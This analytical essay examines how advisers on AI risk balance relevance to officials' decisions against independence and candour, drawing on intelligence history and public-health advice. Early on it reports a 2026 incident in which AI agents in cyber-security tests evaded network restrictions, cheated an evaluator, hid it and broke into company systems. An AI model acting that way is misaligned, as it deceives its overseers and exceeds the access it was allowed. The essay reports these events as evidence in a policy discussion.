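# The tradeoff between decision relevance and independence in AI risk advising

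## Decision relevance, independence and candour in advice on AI risk

Governments get advice on AI risk from state laboratories that test AI models, panels of scientists, think tanks, campaign groups, and outside evaluators who examine companies' models. All of these advisers have to decide how closely to follow the agenda of the officials they advise. Officials can easily use advice on a decision they already have to make. An adviser who keeps more distance can report whatever she thinks matters most, but officials may have no plans to deal with it. The tradeoff between decision relevance and independence concerns how much of one an adviser must give up to have the other, and whether this makes her less candid about the worst risks.

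The worst AI risks are chiefly loss of control, human extinction, and mass-casualty weapons that AI helps someone to build. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, named three conditions for it in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three came together in the summer of 2026. AI agents in OpenAI's cyber-security tests got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel's full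 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability for a severe loss of control, and the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Britain's upper house, notes that experts disagree on when, if ever, the risk will become significant.

### One question, five memos

Suppose a minister asks an adviser whether hospitals and power companies should have to report AI-assisted computer break-ins within three days. The adviser thinks the rule is worth having, but she thinks loss of control of AI, which the minister has not asked about, is the greater danger. She puts the chance that it causes a catastrophe in the next fifteen years at about one in twenty, and would not be surprised to be wrong by a factor of five. She can tailor her memo to the minister's agenda to five different degrees.

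The mildest is the choice of topic. She writes only about the reporting rule and says at the top that she has not tried to rank the dangers of AI. The minister learns nothing about loss of control, but he isn't misled about it, and he can see what the memo leaves out.

She uses framing to present loss of control as part of the minister's own subject. An AI agent that gets out of its test environment and into another company's computers is, from the victim's side, an intruder, so the rule should cover intrusions that no human directed. This framing can be accurate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took the immediate lesson of the OpenAI incident to be that people had overlooked basic cyber-security, and its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The framing is honest as long as the memo includes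 the concern about training. Without it, the minister would suppose that better cyber-security solves the problem.

When advisers tailor their advice to a decision, they start to lose candour through what they emphasise. Suppose an adviser writes a minister four pages on reporting deadlines and adds on the last page that some experts also worry about loss of control. Every sentence is true, but the minister will reasonably conclude that she does not worry about it much, when in fact she rates it above everything else in the memo. She could correct this by adding one sentence that says so.

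Suppose the minister asks for a list of the main dangers from AI, and the adviser lists fraud, break-ins and outages but leaves out loss of control. This differs from choosing a topic because a reader assumes that a list of the main dangers is complete. Thin evidence for a risk doesn't justify leaving it out, as Pamuk (2021) shows in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, because the weight of an outcome in a decision depends on both how likely it is and how bad it would be. If a catastrophe is ten thousand times as bad as a hospital outage and a hundredth as likely, it still counts for a hundred times as much, so an adviser who leaves it out because the evidence is weak may omit the risk that matters most to the minister. An adviser who makes this mistake in good faith hasn't deceived him, but one who knows he will take her silence to mean there is no such danger has, even if everything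 she wrote is true.

A knowing misstatement is deception whatever the adviser's motive. If she falsely writes that specialists consider loss of control very unlikely, or understates her own estimate as one in a thousand, she is being deceptive even if she does it to save a good rule from a minister who dislikes talk of catastrophe.

Pamuk's cases, all from public health, show that real advisers have moved well down this scale. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an American army base, the government's vaccine committee first recommended making a vaccine but not administering it. The director of the Centers for Disease Control then polled the members by telephone on immunising the whole country and got their assent or acquiescence. Several of them later admitted that they had thought a pandemic unlikely, but nobody passed those doubts on to the policymakers. Forty million people were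 vaccinated, the pandemic never came, and a rare nervous disease proved more common among those who had the vaccine. The omission exaggerated a danger, whereas people in this debate mostly fear that omissions will understate one.

The American advice on masks in early 2020 came closer to misstatement. Scientists did not yet know whether masks would slow the spread of COVID-19, and overstating their value might have left hospitals short of supplies. Senior health officials told the public flatly that masks did not protect them, and one official, Anthony Fauci, saw "absolutely no reason whatsoever to wear a mask". They mentioned neither the uncertainty nor the tradeoff they had made on the public's behalf. When the same officials recommended masks in April, the new advice did not take hold, though President Trump's insistence that masks were voluntary also undermined it.

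Britain's experience in the same months is a problem for any scale that treats the choice of topic as harmless. Government modellers were predicting between 250,000 and 500,000 deaths, but the government's main scientific committee, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), did not seriously consider a lockdown, in part because its members believed that the public and politicians would not accept one. On this account, the committee never worked out what it believed about a lockdown, so nobody was hiding a belief. Pamuk grants that no one can establish how much harm the delay did or how far the advisers were to blame for it. But candour doesn't help with a question the adviser has not examined, and an adviser who examines only what she expects to be acceptable has given up some independence, even if she is candid about everything she believes.

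### Why an adviser can have one without the others

Decision relevance is how much advice bears on a choice its recipient faces now and can act on. Independence is an adviser's freedom to choose questions, reach findings and publish them without control by the recipient or a funder. Candour is telling the recipient what one believes about a risk, including its size and one's own uncertainty, even when this is unwelcome. Politicisation is bending analysis, or its use, to serve a policy or political aim. Tailoring advice can lead to politicisation, but a memo that follows the reporting rule is no more political than the rule itself.

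Independence does not guarantee candour, and advisers can be candid without it. The members of the swine flu committee were outside scientists, yet they kept their doubts to themselves. The AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, is part of a government department and is not independent of ministers by any formal standard. Yet its directors were candid about both the risks of AI and their own uncertainty when they wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. His office published the AI Security Institute's letter (2026) the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors told Burnham that "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. They added that there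 was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Burnham was also dealing with cyber-security. He told a parliamentary committee on the same day that there had been an AI-assisted attack on the work and pensions ministry, and that there were more such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. So advisers inside government can raise loss of control with a leader who has a cyber problem to deal with. It is less clear how much courage the letter took. Burnham remarked on how fast AI had risen as a political issue since he took office in July, and we cannot tell from the letter what the same directors would have written to a prime minister who did not want to hear it.

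An adviser can also be independent of one party but not of another. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science, and its writers had full discretion over its content. However, staff of the AI Security Institute served in its secretariat, and AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed drafts, though the writers decided which comments to accept. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. None of this suggests that anyone pressured the writers, but describing an adviser as "independent" is incomplete without specifying from whom and in what respects.

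An adviser may be free to answer questions candidly but not to choose them. Helen Pearson reports in Nature (2024) that Susan Michie, a behavioural researcher, was frustrated by her experience on a group that advised SAGE during the pandemic. The group could respond only to policymakers' questions and never heard whether its answers had been useful. An adviser on AI risk in that position could answer every question candidly and still never address loss of control, because nobody asked about it.

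It is easy to understand why advisers are tempted to tailor their advice. In Nature's survey of science-advice specialists, 78% of those who answered the question agreed that science advisers lack influence in government. Nature approached about 6,000 people and heard from some 400, so the discontented may be over-represented. Advisers also stand to lose access, meaning the chance to keep being heard by decision-makers or to keep examining what they hold. Those who stay silent to protect that access fall into what critics call the effectiveness trap, in which they keep putting off speaking so as to remain influential, and never do speak.

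### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Research on science advice has its own tests of whether an assessment will be of use to anybody. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied water management on the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop breeding and North Atlantic fisheries, and concluded that information needs three attributes before people will act on it:

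- Salience is the relevance of the information to the choices that a decision maker faces.
- Credibility is whether the audience thinks that it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy.
- Legitimacy is whether the audience thinks that the process behind it was fair and took account of the values and interests of those concerned.

Each attribute has a threshold, and advice that falls below any of them tends to go unused, however well it does on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review written for governments, failed on salience. Governments had little interest in the questions the scientists had asked, and largely ignored the review. Cash and colleagues do not say where the thresholds lie, and they think the thresholds vary with the issue and over time. Their scheme is therefore better at explaining failures than at predicting them.

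Raising one attribute can lower another. If officials help to set the questions, they are more likely to get answers they can use, but onlookers may suspect that politics has shaped the science. If scientists shut the officials out to protect their credibility, they lose the people who could have told them which questions mattered. Bringing in more parties for the sake of fairness can widen the subject until it no longer matches anyone's decision. Canada's Atlantic fisheries show the first of these costs. The scientific committee that assessed fish stocks there worked in close connection with the fisheries department, and inshore fishermen came to regard its science as subject to the department's politics. They had a point about the data too, since the assessments drew on catches by the offshore fleet and had no means of taking in the falling catches inshore. The northern cod then collapsed.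 (The same worry about closeness divided two American writers on intelligence, Sherman Kent and Willmoore Kendall, in 1949.)

Decision relevance and independence do not always conflict. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers decide what they want to know about the aquifer under their land, for example how fast it would drain if the district capped pumping. Federal and university scientists then build the model and submit their work to peer review, and the users have no say in the results. A local official and an agricultural adviser carry messages between the two groups. It is uncertain whether this arrangement would work for AI advice, because the farmers know that their water is running out, whereas a minister may not know to ask about loss of control. Cash and colleagues observe that information can fail by arriving too early in the life of an issue, as well as too late.

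Salience is close to decision relevance, and independence contributes to both credibility and legitimacy, but none of these three criteria corresponds to candour. All three are judged by an audience, which cannot fault an adviser for an omission it does not know about. A minister who receives a list of dangers that leaves out loss of control may still find it relevant, expert and fair. Evidence that officials use tailored advice therefore does not show that the advisers have told them what they believe.

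### Who pays the advisers and who can silence them

Five kinds of adviser matter for AI risk. The arrangements differ from one organisation to the next, but the usual pattern is this:

| Kind of adviser | Who pays | Who can silence it |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | A government department | Ministers, who control its budget and remit |
| Expert panel | Governments or international bodies, which supply its staff | Its sponsors, who can narrow its mandate or let it lapse |
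| Think tank | Foundations, governments, companies or private donors | A funder who declines to renew, or its own management |
| Campaign group | Donors | Its donors; officials can only stop listening |
| Outside evaluator | Foundations, or the companies whose models it tests | The company, which controls access and may limit publication |

Formal rules can close some of these routes. The UN panel's 40 members serve in their personal capacity, and its findings need no approval from the UN, although the General Assembly appointed the members and limited their work to non-military AI. Other dependencies are less obvious. The AI Security Institute answers to a government department, but it also needs AI companies' cooperation to test their leading models before release. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed to British politicians that the institute become an independent regulator under the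 same department. It would then have legal power over the companies, but its independence from ministers would still depend on what powers the law gave them over it.

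## How close intelligence analysts should stand to policymakers

Intelligence analysts, like the staff of the AI Security Institute, work for the government they advise. American analysts have argued since 1949 about how close they should be to the officials who use their work, and enough of their record is now public to check some of the arguments against what happened.

### Kent and Kendall

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, spent the Second World War in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. After the war, the State Department took over the branch and divided its analysts among the regional bureaus, where they worked directly under the officials who made policy. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). In *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Davis calls it probably the most influential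 book ever written on American intelligence analysis.

Kent wanted analysts to have an organisation of their own, so that no policymaking boss could tell them what to conclude. He also wanted them to press policymakers constantly for "guidance", by which he meant knowledge of what the policymakers were trying to do and needed to find out. The analyst would stand behind the policymakers "with the book open at the right page", draw attention to facts they were neglecting and, if they asked, compare courses of action without choosing one. Kent knew that analysts who worked under policy officials would waste time on trivial questions and tend to skew their analysis to suit a boss's wishes and fears. He thought good administration could fix the first problem, but he saw no fix for the second.

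Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run Latin American research in the agency that became the CIA, reviewed the book in the same year and thought Kent had misunderstood the analyst's job. Kent's analysts tried to predict events, as if the future were "a tape all printed up inside a machine". Kendall wanted them to tell leaders which parts of a situation American action could change. For example, he thought an analyst should identify the factors that would decide whether and when General de Gaulle took power, and explain how outsiders could influence them, rather than forecast that he would take power in six months. Kendall also complained that analysts treated alternatives to current American policy as a domestic matter and so never considered them, and that they wrote for middle-ranking planners instead of elected leaders.

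Kent never answered Kendall in print. Both men wanted analysis to be useful, but Kendall's standard is stricter and closer to decision relevance, since it requires that the reader be able to act on the analysis. One drawback, which Kendall did not dwell on, is that an analyst who looks only for things her reader can change may have little to report about a danger that nobody yet knows how to reduce.

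Kent wrote in 1949 that it was more dangerous for intelligence to be too far from policy than too close, as both Davis and Gomez (2023), in *Intelligence and Policymaking*, point out. He held back from merging the two only because he feared the cure would be "too heroic". Later writers nonetheless often remember him as an advocate of distance. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, for instance, contrasts his view that analysts must keep their distance with the warning of Robert Gates, a later CIA director, that detached analysis goes unread.

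The popular picture comes partly from Kent's later career. He headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, and near the end of his tenure he warned a colleague that analysts who went "downtown" to see policy officials would begin to "serve power rather than truth". In his last published words on the subject, he advised analysts to aim to be knowledgeable and believed, and to let influence come third. Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in the 1980s, wanted analysts "down in the trenches with the policymakers", but experienced analysts in a course Davis taught cited Kent as their reason to keep their distance.

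### A warning takes two people

Kent returned to the subject in lectures to trainee analysts between 1971 and 1973. In his notes, which Davis (2003) reproduces in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, he wrote that a warning is complete only when its recipient "hears, believes, and acts". By this definition, an official who believes a report but does nothing has not been warned, though the action can be as small as calling colleagues together to discuss the threat.

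Kent thought most warning failures came from the different incentives of analysts and officials. The analyst dreads missing an event, so she warns of too many. The official knows this, and he also knows that she has missed important things before. He is busy, and taking a warning seriously gives him more work. Kent reckoned that planning for a minor crisis in a small country might occupy a hundred officers. He told his students that an analyst could really jolt such an official only by pushing her conclusions further than her evidence allowed, but he advised against it: "It ain't honest. It ain't prudent." False alarms would also make the official less likely to believe her next time. Kent suggested modest remedies. Analysts should warn sparingly, officials should try not to grow callous, and above all the two should talk more. When it came to warning, the older Kent still thought that analysts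 and officials stood too far apart.

Kent's analyst warned of events that were important, likely, and neither too near nor too far off. The adviser whom the minister asked about the reporting rule could not warn of a loss-of-control catastrophe under these tests, because she puts the chance at one in twenty over fifteen years, which is neither likely nor soon. But Kent excluded the gravest danger of his time, a Soviet military attack, from these tests because a standing committee and a full-time centre already watched for it. An adviser who applied the tests to AI without checking that somebody was keeping a similar watch for loss of control would leave out the risk she considers most serious.

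### How analysis gets bent

Kent feared what later writers call politicisation. These writers distinguish several forms of it, and an analyst's distance from policymakers matters more for some forms than for others.

The crudest form of politicization is direct pressure, in which a leader tries to change a conclusion by offering rewards or threatening punishment. In *The Perils of Politicization*, Pillar draws on his 28 years at the CIA and thinks this is uncommon and not very effective. It is easier to resist because everybody can see that it is improper.

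Leaders can also signal the answer they want without telling analysts what to write. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) calls this indirect politicisation. It gives the example of President Ford, who in 1976, under attack from the right of his own party, let a group of well-known hardliners challenge the official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Asking the same question many times has a similar effect, as when the George W. Bush administration kept asking for any links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Pillar points out that such requests bias the overall picture even if analysts answer each one scrupulously, because the volume of paperwork makes it seem that there must be something to find. Policymakers then forget that their own interest produced the paperwork.

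In Pillar's view, most politicisation happens without any signal from policymakers. Analysts follow the news, so they know what their leaders are arguing for. Most of their judgments are matters of degree and rest on thin evidence, so even a faint awareness of what leaders want to hear can sway those judgments. Managers ask harder questions about drafts that will annoy the White House, and analysts learn to avoid writing such drafts. *On the Politicization of Intelligence* (Tomes 2015) reports that Gates warned CIA staff about this in 1992, when he included "pandering" to policymakers among the faults to guard against.

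Policymakers can also misuse honest analysis by quoting only the parts that suit them. An intelligence officer who sees this happen can't easily correct it, because she is not allowed to argue in public with the people she works for.

Sometimes analysts and officials believe the same thing and stop testing it. Rovner treats this as a separate fault, "excessive harmony", and attributes it partly to groupthink and partly to wishful thinking, on which he cites the political scientist Robert Jervis. Kent's example was the September 1962 estimate that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. After the missiles turned up, he asked the government's four leading Soviet experts what they had thought beforehand, and they admitted they had believed the estimate. Pillar says politicisation was involved in the same estimate, since the officials who approved it knew that President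 Kennedy would not welcome the opposite conclusion. Both accounts may be right, and it is hard to see what evidence would distinguish between them.

Analysts also have their own policy preferences. *Politicization and Advantage* (Warner 2019) describes how CIA economists insisted from 1965 to 1970 that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. Documents from Cambodian officers eventually proved them wrong. A CIA historian who interviewed the participants found that some had been determined not to give the American military an excuse to widen the war.

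The political scientist Richard Betts defends one kind of politicisation. Warner and Tomes both report that he thinks it useful to present an assessment in a way that engages policymakers' concerns, provided that their preferences never determine its judgments. This rule is close to the distinction between an honest framing and a misstatement in the memo to the minister, but it helps less with emphasis. Pillar shows that analysts can change a paper's message without changing any of its judgments, by moving a sentence or turning an exception into the main clause. The adviser who puts loss of control on her last page follows Betts's rule but still gives the minister the wrong idea.

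These definitions affect how common the problem looks. Zulauf's article on the work of the analysts' ombudsperson, *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, reports that surveys and evaluations show politicisation to be rare. Pillar expects policymakers' preferences to have some influence on most judgments. Surveys count only what analysts notice and are willing to report, so they do not refute him, but he cannot measure adjustments that analysts make without realising it. He concedes that very few instances can be proved, because nobody can know what the same analysts would have written in a different political climate.

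### The proximity hypothesis and how to test it

Stephen Marrin, a scholar of intelligence and former CIA analyst, restated the old argument as a testable claim. His proximity hypothesis, which Rovner quotes, is that agencies close to policymakers produce useful analysis that is liable to distortion, while distant agencies produce objective analysis that does little to improve decisions. Marrin measures closeness by an agency's formal and symbolic autonomy, its physical distance from the centre of policymaking, and how often its chiefs meet senior officials.

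A fair test needs a way to recognise distortion that does not depend on whether the analysis turned out to be wrong. Rovner looks for documents showing that leaders demanded certain findings. Where there are none, he asks whether several people independently complained of pressure, whether analysts suddenly abandoned their usual methods, and whether they removed uncertainty or dissent that did not suit the policy. He then compares cases in which closeness differed:

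| Case | Closeness to policymakers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1964 | CIA director on cold terms with the president | The White House ignored unwelcome estimates |
| Vietnam, 1967 | CIA director respected, with a regular seat in high-level discussions | The White House forced the CIA to accept a lower count of the enemy |
| Soviet missiles, 1969 | President Nixon hostile to the CIA and its director | The administration pressed for more alarming estimates |
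| Iraq, 2002, United States | Agencies fairly separate from policy | Leaders pressed for certainty |
| Iraq, 2002, Britain | Agencies closely interwoven with policy | Leaders pressed for certainty |

The two Vietnam cases fit the hypothesis, but the Soviet case goes against it, because Nixon's administration pressured an agency that it kept at arm's length. The Iraq cases do not fit it well either, since leaders in both countries manipulated the estimates even though British analysts sat much closer to policy. Rovner's own explanation is that leaders bend intelligence for political reasons, when they have publicly committed to a policy and face opponents who could damage it or them. They then want the agencies' endorsement, which is unusually persuasive because the agencies hold secrets.

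Evidence from inside the American system also weakens the hypothesis. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research shares a building with the diplomats it serves, and its analysts attend their meetings, but it dissented from the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, as did the Department of Energy. In *Intelligence and Policy*, Miller (2018) cites the bureau as proof that analysts can work beside policymakers and keep their judgment, as long as their superiors back them. His ideal comes from Percy Cradock, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee and wanted intelligence and policy in adjoining rooms with "thin partition walls, as in cheap hotels". Miller served in the bureau for 25 years and isn't neutral, but its dissent is on record.

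Distance may still be useful. Rovner chose to study nearly all the major American episodes of politicisation over four decades, so his cases can show that distance sometimes fails, but not how often it has prevented politicisation. Governments also do not set the distance at random. Lamanna (2011), in *Theoretical Reasons for Variations in the Intelligence-Policymaking Distance in the United States*, compares America with Britain and looks for causes such as how secretive and centralised each system is. If those features also affect how inclined leaders are to interfere, a simple comparison of close and distant agencies will mislead.

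The other half of the hypothesis, that distance makes analysis less useful, has been tested less rigorously. Gomez argues that separation has preserved an ethic of objectivity in analysis but made it increasingly irrelevant, because analysts often choose topics with little input from policymakers and without knowing who needs the result. He wants to place analysts inside policy offices. He relies on Marrin's later case studies, which found that closeness does not necessarily distort analysis, and he sees no evidence that separation stops policymakers from distorting finished analysis.

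### Vietnam, 1967

By 1967 President Johnson had publicly committed himself to a strategy of wearing the enemy down, and support for the war was falling. The strategy made sense only if the enemy was running out of men. CIA analysts, including Samuel Adams, believed that enemy forces were much larger and more resilient than the military command reported. The data were ambiguous, and much of the disagreement was about whom to count as the enemy. Rovner considers both sides' rules plausible.

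The White House pressed the CIA to accept the lower figure. The resulting estimate excluded, by definition, certain militias that the CIA's analysts had wanted to include, which kept the total below the number the command was determined not to exceed without anyone having to write down a false one. The CIA's senior negotiator said that they had squared the circle. Readers who wanted the fuller picture had to look in the footnotes and back pages.

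In early 1968, communist forces attacked towns and bases across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Curlee writes that the scale of the offensive exposed the suppressed numbers. The attacks embarrassed those who had claimed that the enemy was nearly exhausted, but they could not settle whether part-time militias should count as soldiers.

In 1964, by contrast, Johnson's officials made no attempt to change a CIA estimate that challenged the domino theory, the belief that neighbouring countries would fall to communism if South Vietnam did. The estimate undercut the whole rationale for American intervention, but Johnson had not yet committed himself to intervening, and few people at home opposed him. The analysts could be candid because their conclusions did not threaten anybody, which is also why the estimate had no effect.

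### Yugoslavia, 1990

In October 1990 American intelligence agencies completed an estimate called *Yugoslavia Transformed*. The analysts knew that the communist party that had held the federation together had collapsed and that Slovenia, Croatia and Serbia had incompatible aims. They forecast that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within one year and would probably dissolve within two. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, fighting followed, and the old federation was gone by the spring of 1992. The analysts wrongly thought full-scale war between the republics was unlikely, but they expected bitter and lasting communal violence.

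The forecast made almost no difference. Washington was occupied with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, German reunification and the Soviet Union's troubles, and it kept supporting Yugoslav unity into the summer of 1991. The analysts' forecast was accurate, but by Kent's definition they had not completed a warning.

Kendall's criticism applies here with some force. The analysts told their readers that the United States and its allies could do little to keep Yugoslavia together. This may well have been true, but it gave busy officials a reason to turn to something else. The analysts could have added what outsiders might do about the way the country broke up, for example by discouraging the use of force or preparing for refugees. That might not have persuaded an administration with so much else to deal with, but it would have given officials something to decide without making the forecast any less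 gloomy.

### Iraq, 2002

American agencies had little direct evidence in 2002 about whether Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. They knew that Saddam Hussein had once had chemical weapons and had obstructed inspectors, and most people inside and outside government assumed that he had kept some. Members of Congress asked for an estimate before voting on whether to authorise war, and the agencies prepared it in haste. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State and Energy departments recorded their disagreements in footnotes, including over a purchase of aluminium tubes that most agencies linked to the nuclear programme. One important source, an informant codenamed Curveball, had made up his story.

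The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no weapons stockpiles. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee reported that it had found no case of anyone pressuring analysts to change their reporting on Iraqi weapons, and in 2005 a presidential commission likewise found no political pressure on the assessments. Some people concluded that the intelligence had not been politicised.

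Others object that the inquiries looked for only one form of politicisation. Tomes recounts that Republicans and Democrats on the Senate committee had agreed to postpone examining how the administration had used the intelligence. When the committee published a further report in 2008, its Democratic chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, said that the administration had presented as fact claims that were "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent". Officials had released information on the weapons programmes without including agencies' dissents, and then stopped the agencies from voicing them.

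Pillar, who was the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, thinks the analysis itself suffered, as well as the way it was used. Analysts knew that the administration wanted war, and he thinks this is almost certainly part of the reason they did not look harder at less obvious explanations for Saddam's behaviour. Resisting claims of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda had also left them much less willing to start another dispute. Rovner notes that the estimates grew more ominous in the second half of 2002 although no new information justified the change.

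The inquiries' finding and the objection are compatible. Analysts could truthfully tell an investigator that no one had told them to change a conclusion, even if they had long since learned which conclusions would cause trouble. But the belief that Iraq had weapons was so widely shared that many analysts might have reached the same conclusion under a president with no plans for war. The evidence is strongest that policymakers used intelligence selectively. The claim that analysts anticipated what policymakers wanted is plausible, and probably right to some degree, but it depends more on the judgment of participants like Pillar, who had a stake in how people explained the failure.

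### Directive 203

After the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq, Congress passed a law in 2004 that strengthened the rules for analysis. The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence applies to all American intelligence agencies. Analysts must be objective, and nobody may shape an assessment to advocate a policy. Analysts must also deliver assessments in time for the customer to act on them, address issues relevant to that customer, and explain the implications, including, as Kendall would have wanted, "factors affecting opportunities for action".

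The directive can require both relevance and objectivity because relevance governs the subject of a paper and what the analyst draws out of it, while objectivity governs her judgments. Several of its detailed rules would also have helped the minister. It requires analysts to consider alternative possibilities, particularly where an unlikely event could have a large impact, and forbids them to avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. It also says that customers should take away the message the analyst meant to send, which rules out leaving her greatest worry to the last page.

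The rules on probability are harder to apply to a risk like loss of control. Analysts have to use a fixed vocabulary, in which "almost no chance" means 1 to 5%, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, and "unlikely" means 20 to 45%. The adviser's estimate of one in twenty falls on the boundary between the first two. If she could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the true figure might be anywhere from 1 to 25%, a range that reaches into all three bands. A minister who sees "almost no chance" may read no further. The directive also requires her to explain the basis of her uncertainty, and for a catastrophe she would do better to give the number, the range and the size of the harm together.

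Reviewers apply the standard to one paper at a time, so they can miss problems with a series. Every paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda could have met the standard while the series as a whole misled readers, because leaders had chosen the questions. Another weakness, according to Curlee, who has worked as a CIA analyst and on the National Security Council staff, is that the directive binds analysts but not the leaders who can bury their work. The ombudsman who hears complaints works in the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The director can rewrite the rules, and in 2025 dismissed two senior analysts over an assessment that the White House disliked.

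### How far the comparison carries to AI

Kent sorted the statements in an estimate into facts, secrets that somebody knows, and mysteries that nobody can know yet. Enemy strength in Vietnam and weapons in Iraq were mostly secrets, and the occupation of Iraq eventually showed which agencies had been right. Evaluators can settle some questions about loss of control in a similar way, by testing whether today's models deceive people or evade restrictions. Whether people will be able to correct much more capable systems is still a mystery, and even the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in 2026 provide only indirect evidence.

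This makes an AI adviser harder to hold to account than an intelligence analyst. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty and nothing happens for fifteen years, her estimate may have been right, far too high or far too low. Pillar's account of how preferences influence uncertain judgments should therefore apply to her at least as strongly. A minister who dislikes talk of catastrophe could push her estimate down, and funders or colleagues who expect catastrophe could push it up.

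An analyst's long experience may help less with an unprecedented event than with a familiar problem. Davis observes in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* that experts may have more to unlearn in such cases, and that specialists once thought both the Soviet collapse and German reunification unlikely. This is a reason to listen to people who expect a sharp break with the past, but only a weak reason to believe them, because Davis's examples include only breaks that occurred. John McCone, the CIA's director in 1962, correctly suspected that the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba, but Kent commented that an intuition without supporting argument would not have converted anybody.

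An outside adviser on AI, unlike an intelligence officer, can publicly correct a minister who misquotes her. She is also less likely to face the pressure that Rovner describes, because a think tank without secret information adds little authority to a minister's case. The AI Security Institute is less free to correct ministers because it belongs to the government, and it is more likely to face pressure because it tests models the public has not seen, which makes its endorsement valuable. It also needs the cooperation of AI companies, a difficulty that analysts of the Soviet Union did not have.

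The comparison between intelligence analysts and AI advisers is weakest on advocacy. American intelligence officers are not supposed to recommend policies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* follows a similar rule. Many other AI advisers campaign for particular laws, as ControlAI does for a statutory regulator. Kent warned that analysts who strive for influence may come to seem "just another policy voice", and the Sihanoukville affair shows that policy preferences can damage the analysis as well as its reputation. Yet anyone who concludes that AI may kill a great many people will want governments to prevent it, so an adviser's support for regulation does not show that her policy preferences produced her forecast. To help judge whether they did, a minister can ask her what developments would change her judgment, which Directive 203 already requires intelligence analysts to state.

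## The case for advising within the current policy agenda

Willmoore Kendall thought an analyst should tell leaders what they could change. Some people who advise governments on AI risk follow a similar rule. They expect AI to do enormous harm unless governments act, but they start with what an official is already trying to do because they think this is the most likely way to get the official to act at all. This is an insider strategy, which seeks change through trusted work with officials, while an outsider strategy relies on public argument and pressure.

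Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), in *The invisible side of AI governance*, makes the case from experience. He co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which advises ministers' offices in Paris and international bodies. He came from technical research and at first found this kind of work "alien and slightly distasteful". About 70% of CeSIA's work now consists of private memos and letters, each sent to a single policymaker.

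### A few people with little time

In France, very few people decide AI policy. The president's office sets the long-term direction. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute does, what France invests in, and what it puts on the agenda when it chairs the G7. Parliament matters much less, partly because the European Union has already legislated on AI for its members. Segerie would rather talk to the two or three people in the executive who matter than try to persuade a whole parliament.

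He thinks the same holds internationally, since there is no world parliament and officials run nearly every forum that deals with AI. Even the EU's AI Act depends on the officials who enforce it, and it does not cover military AI or models that companies use only internally. The argument is weaker in Britain, where prime ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can force a government to act. Segerie accepts that ControlAI's focus on legislators makes sense there.

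The few people who make the decisions are also hard to reach. Most of the senior officials he works with in continental Europe do not take Twitter seriously as a source. When CeSIA studied its LinkedIn account, it found that most likes came from people already in AI safety and that only direct messages had reached policymakers.

One conversation is rarely enough either. In a follow-up essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Segerie cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. He expects almost nothing from half an hour with a minister's chief of staff who has twenty other priorities. The two settings are not much alike, and a chief of staff with a decision to make may be more willing to learn than a voter. But if single meetings have so little effect, the adviser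 needs the official to invite her back.

### Three ways to run a meeting

Segerie began with an approach he calls the bazooka. The adviser delivers a prepared briefing without spending much time on what the official needs, and treats the meeting as her only chance. In the case of the minister and the reporting rule, she would use her half hour to explain loss of control, and he would still not know whether hospitals should report break-ins within three days.

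A useful assistant listens first to find out what the official is working on that month. She then sends him a short note on a question that puzzles him, even if it isn't the subject she cares about most, or introduces him to someone he should know. In the note, she often tells him that he can safely support a measure because another official document already uses the same language. CeSIA commissioned a poll in which French people favoured "red lines" for AI by nine to one, and Segerie uses it to show political advisers that supporting the idea is politically safe.

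Weeks or months later, the official has a question closer to the adviser's real concern, and he calls her. By then he trusts her, and Segerie thinks her larger message can get through.

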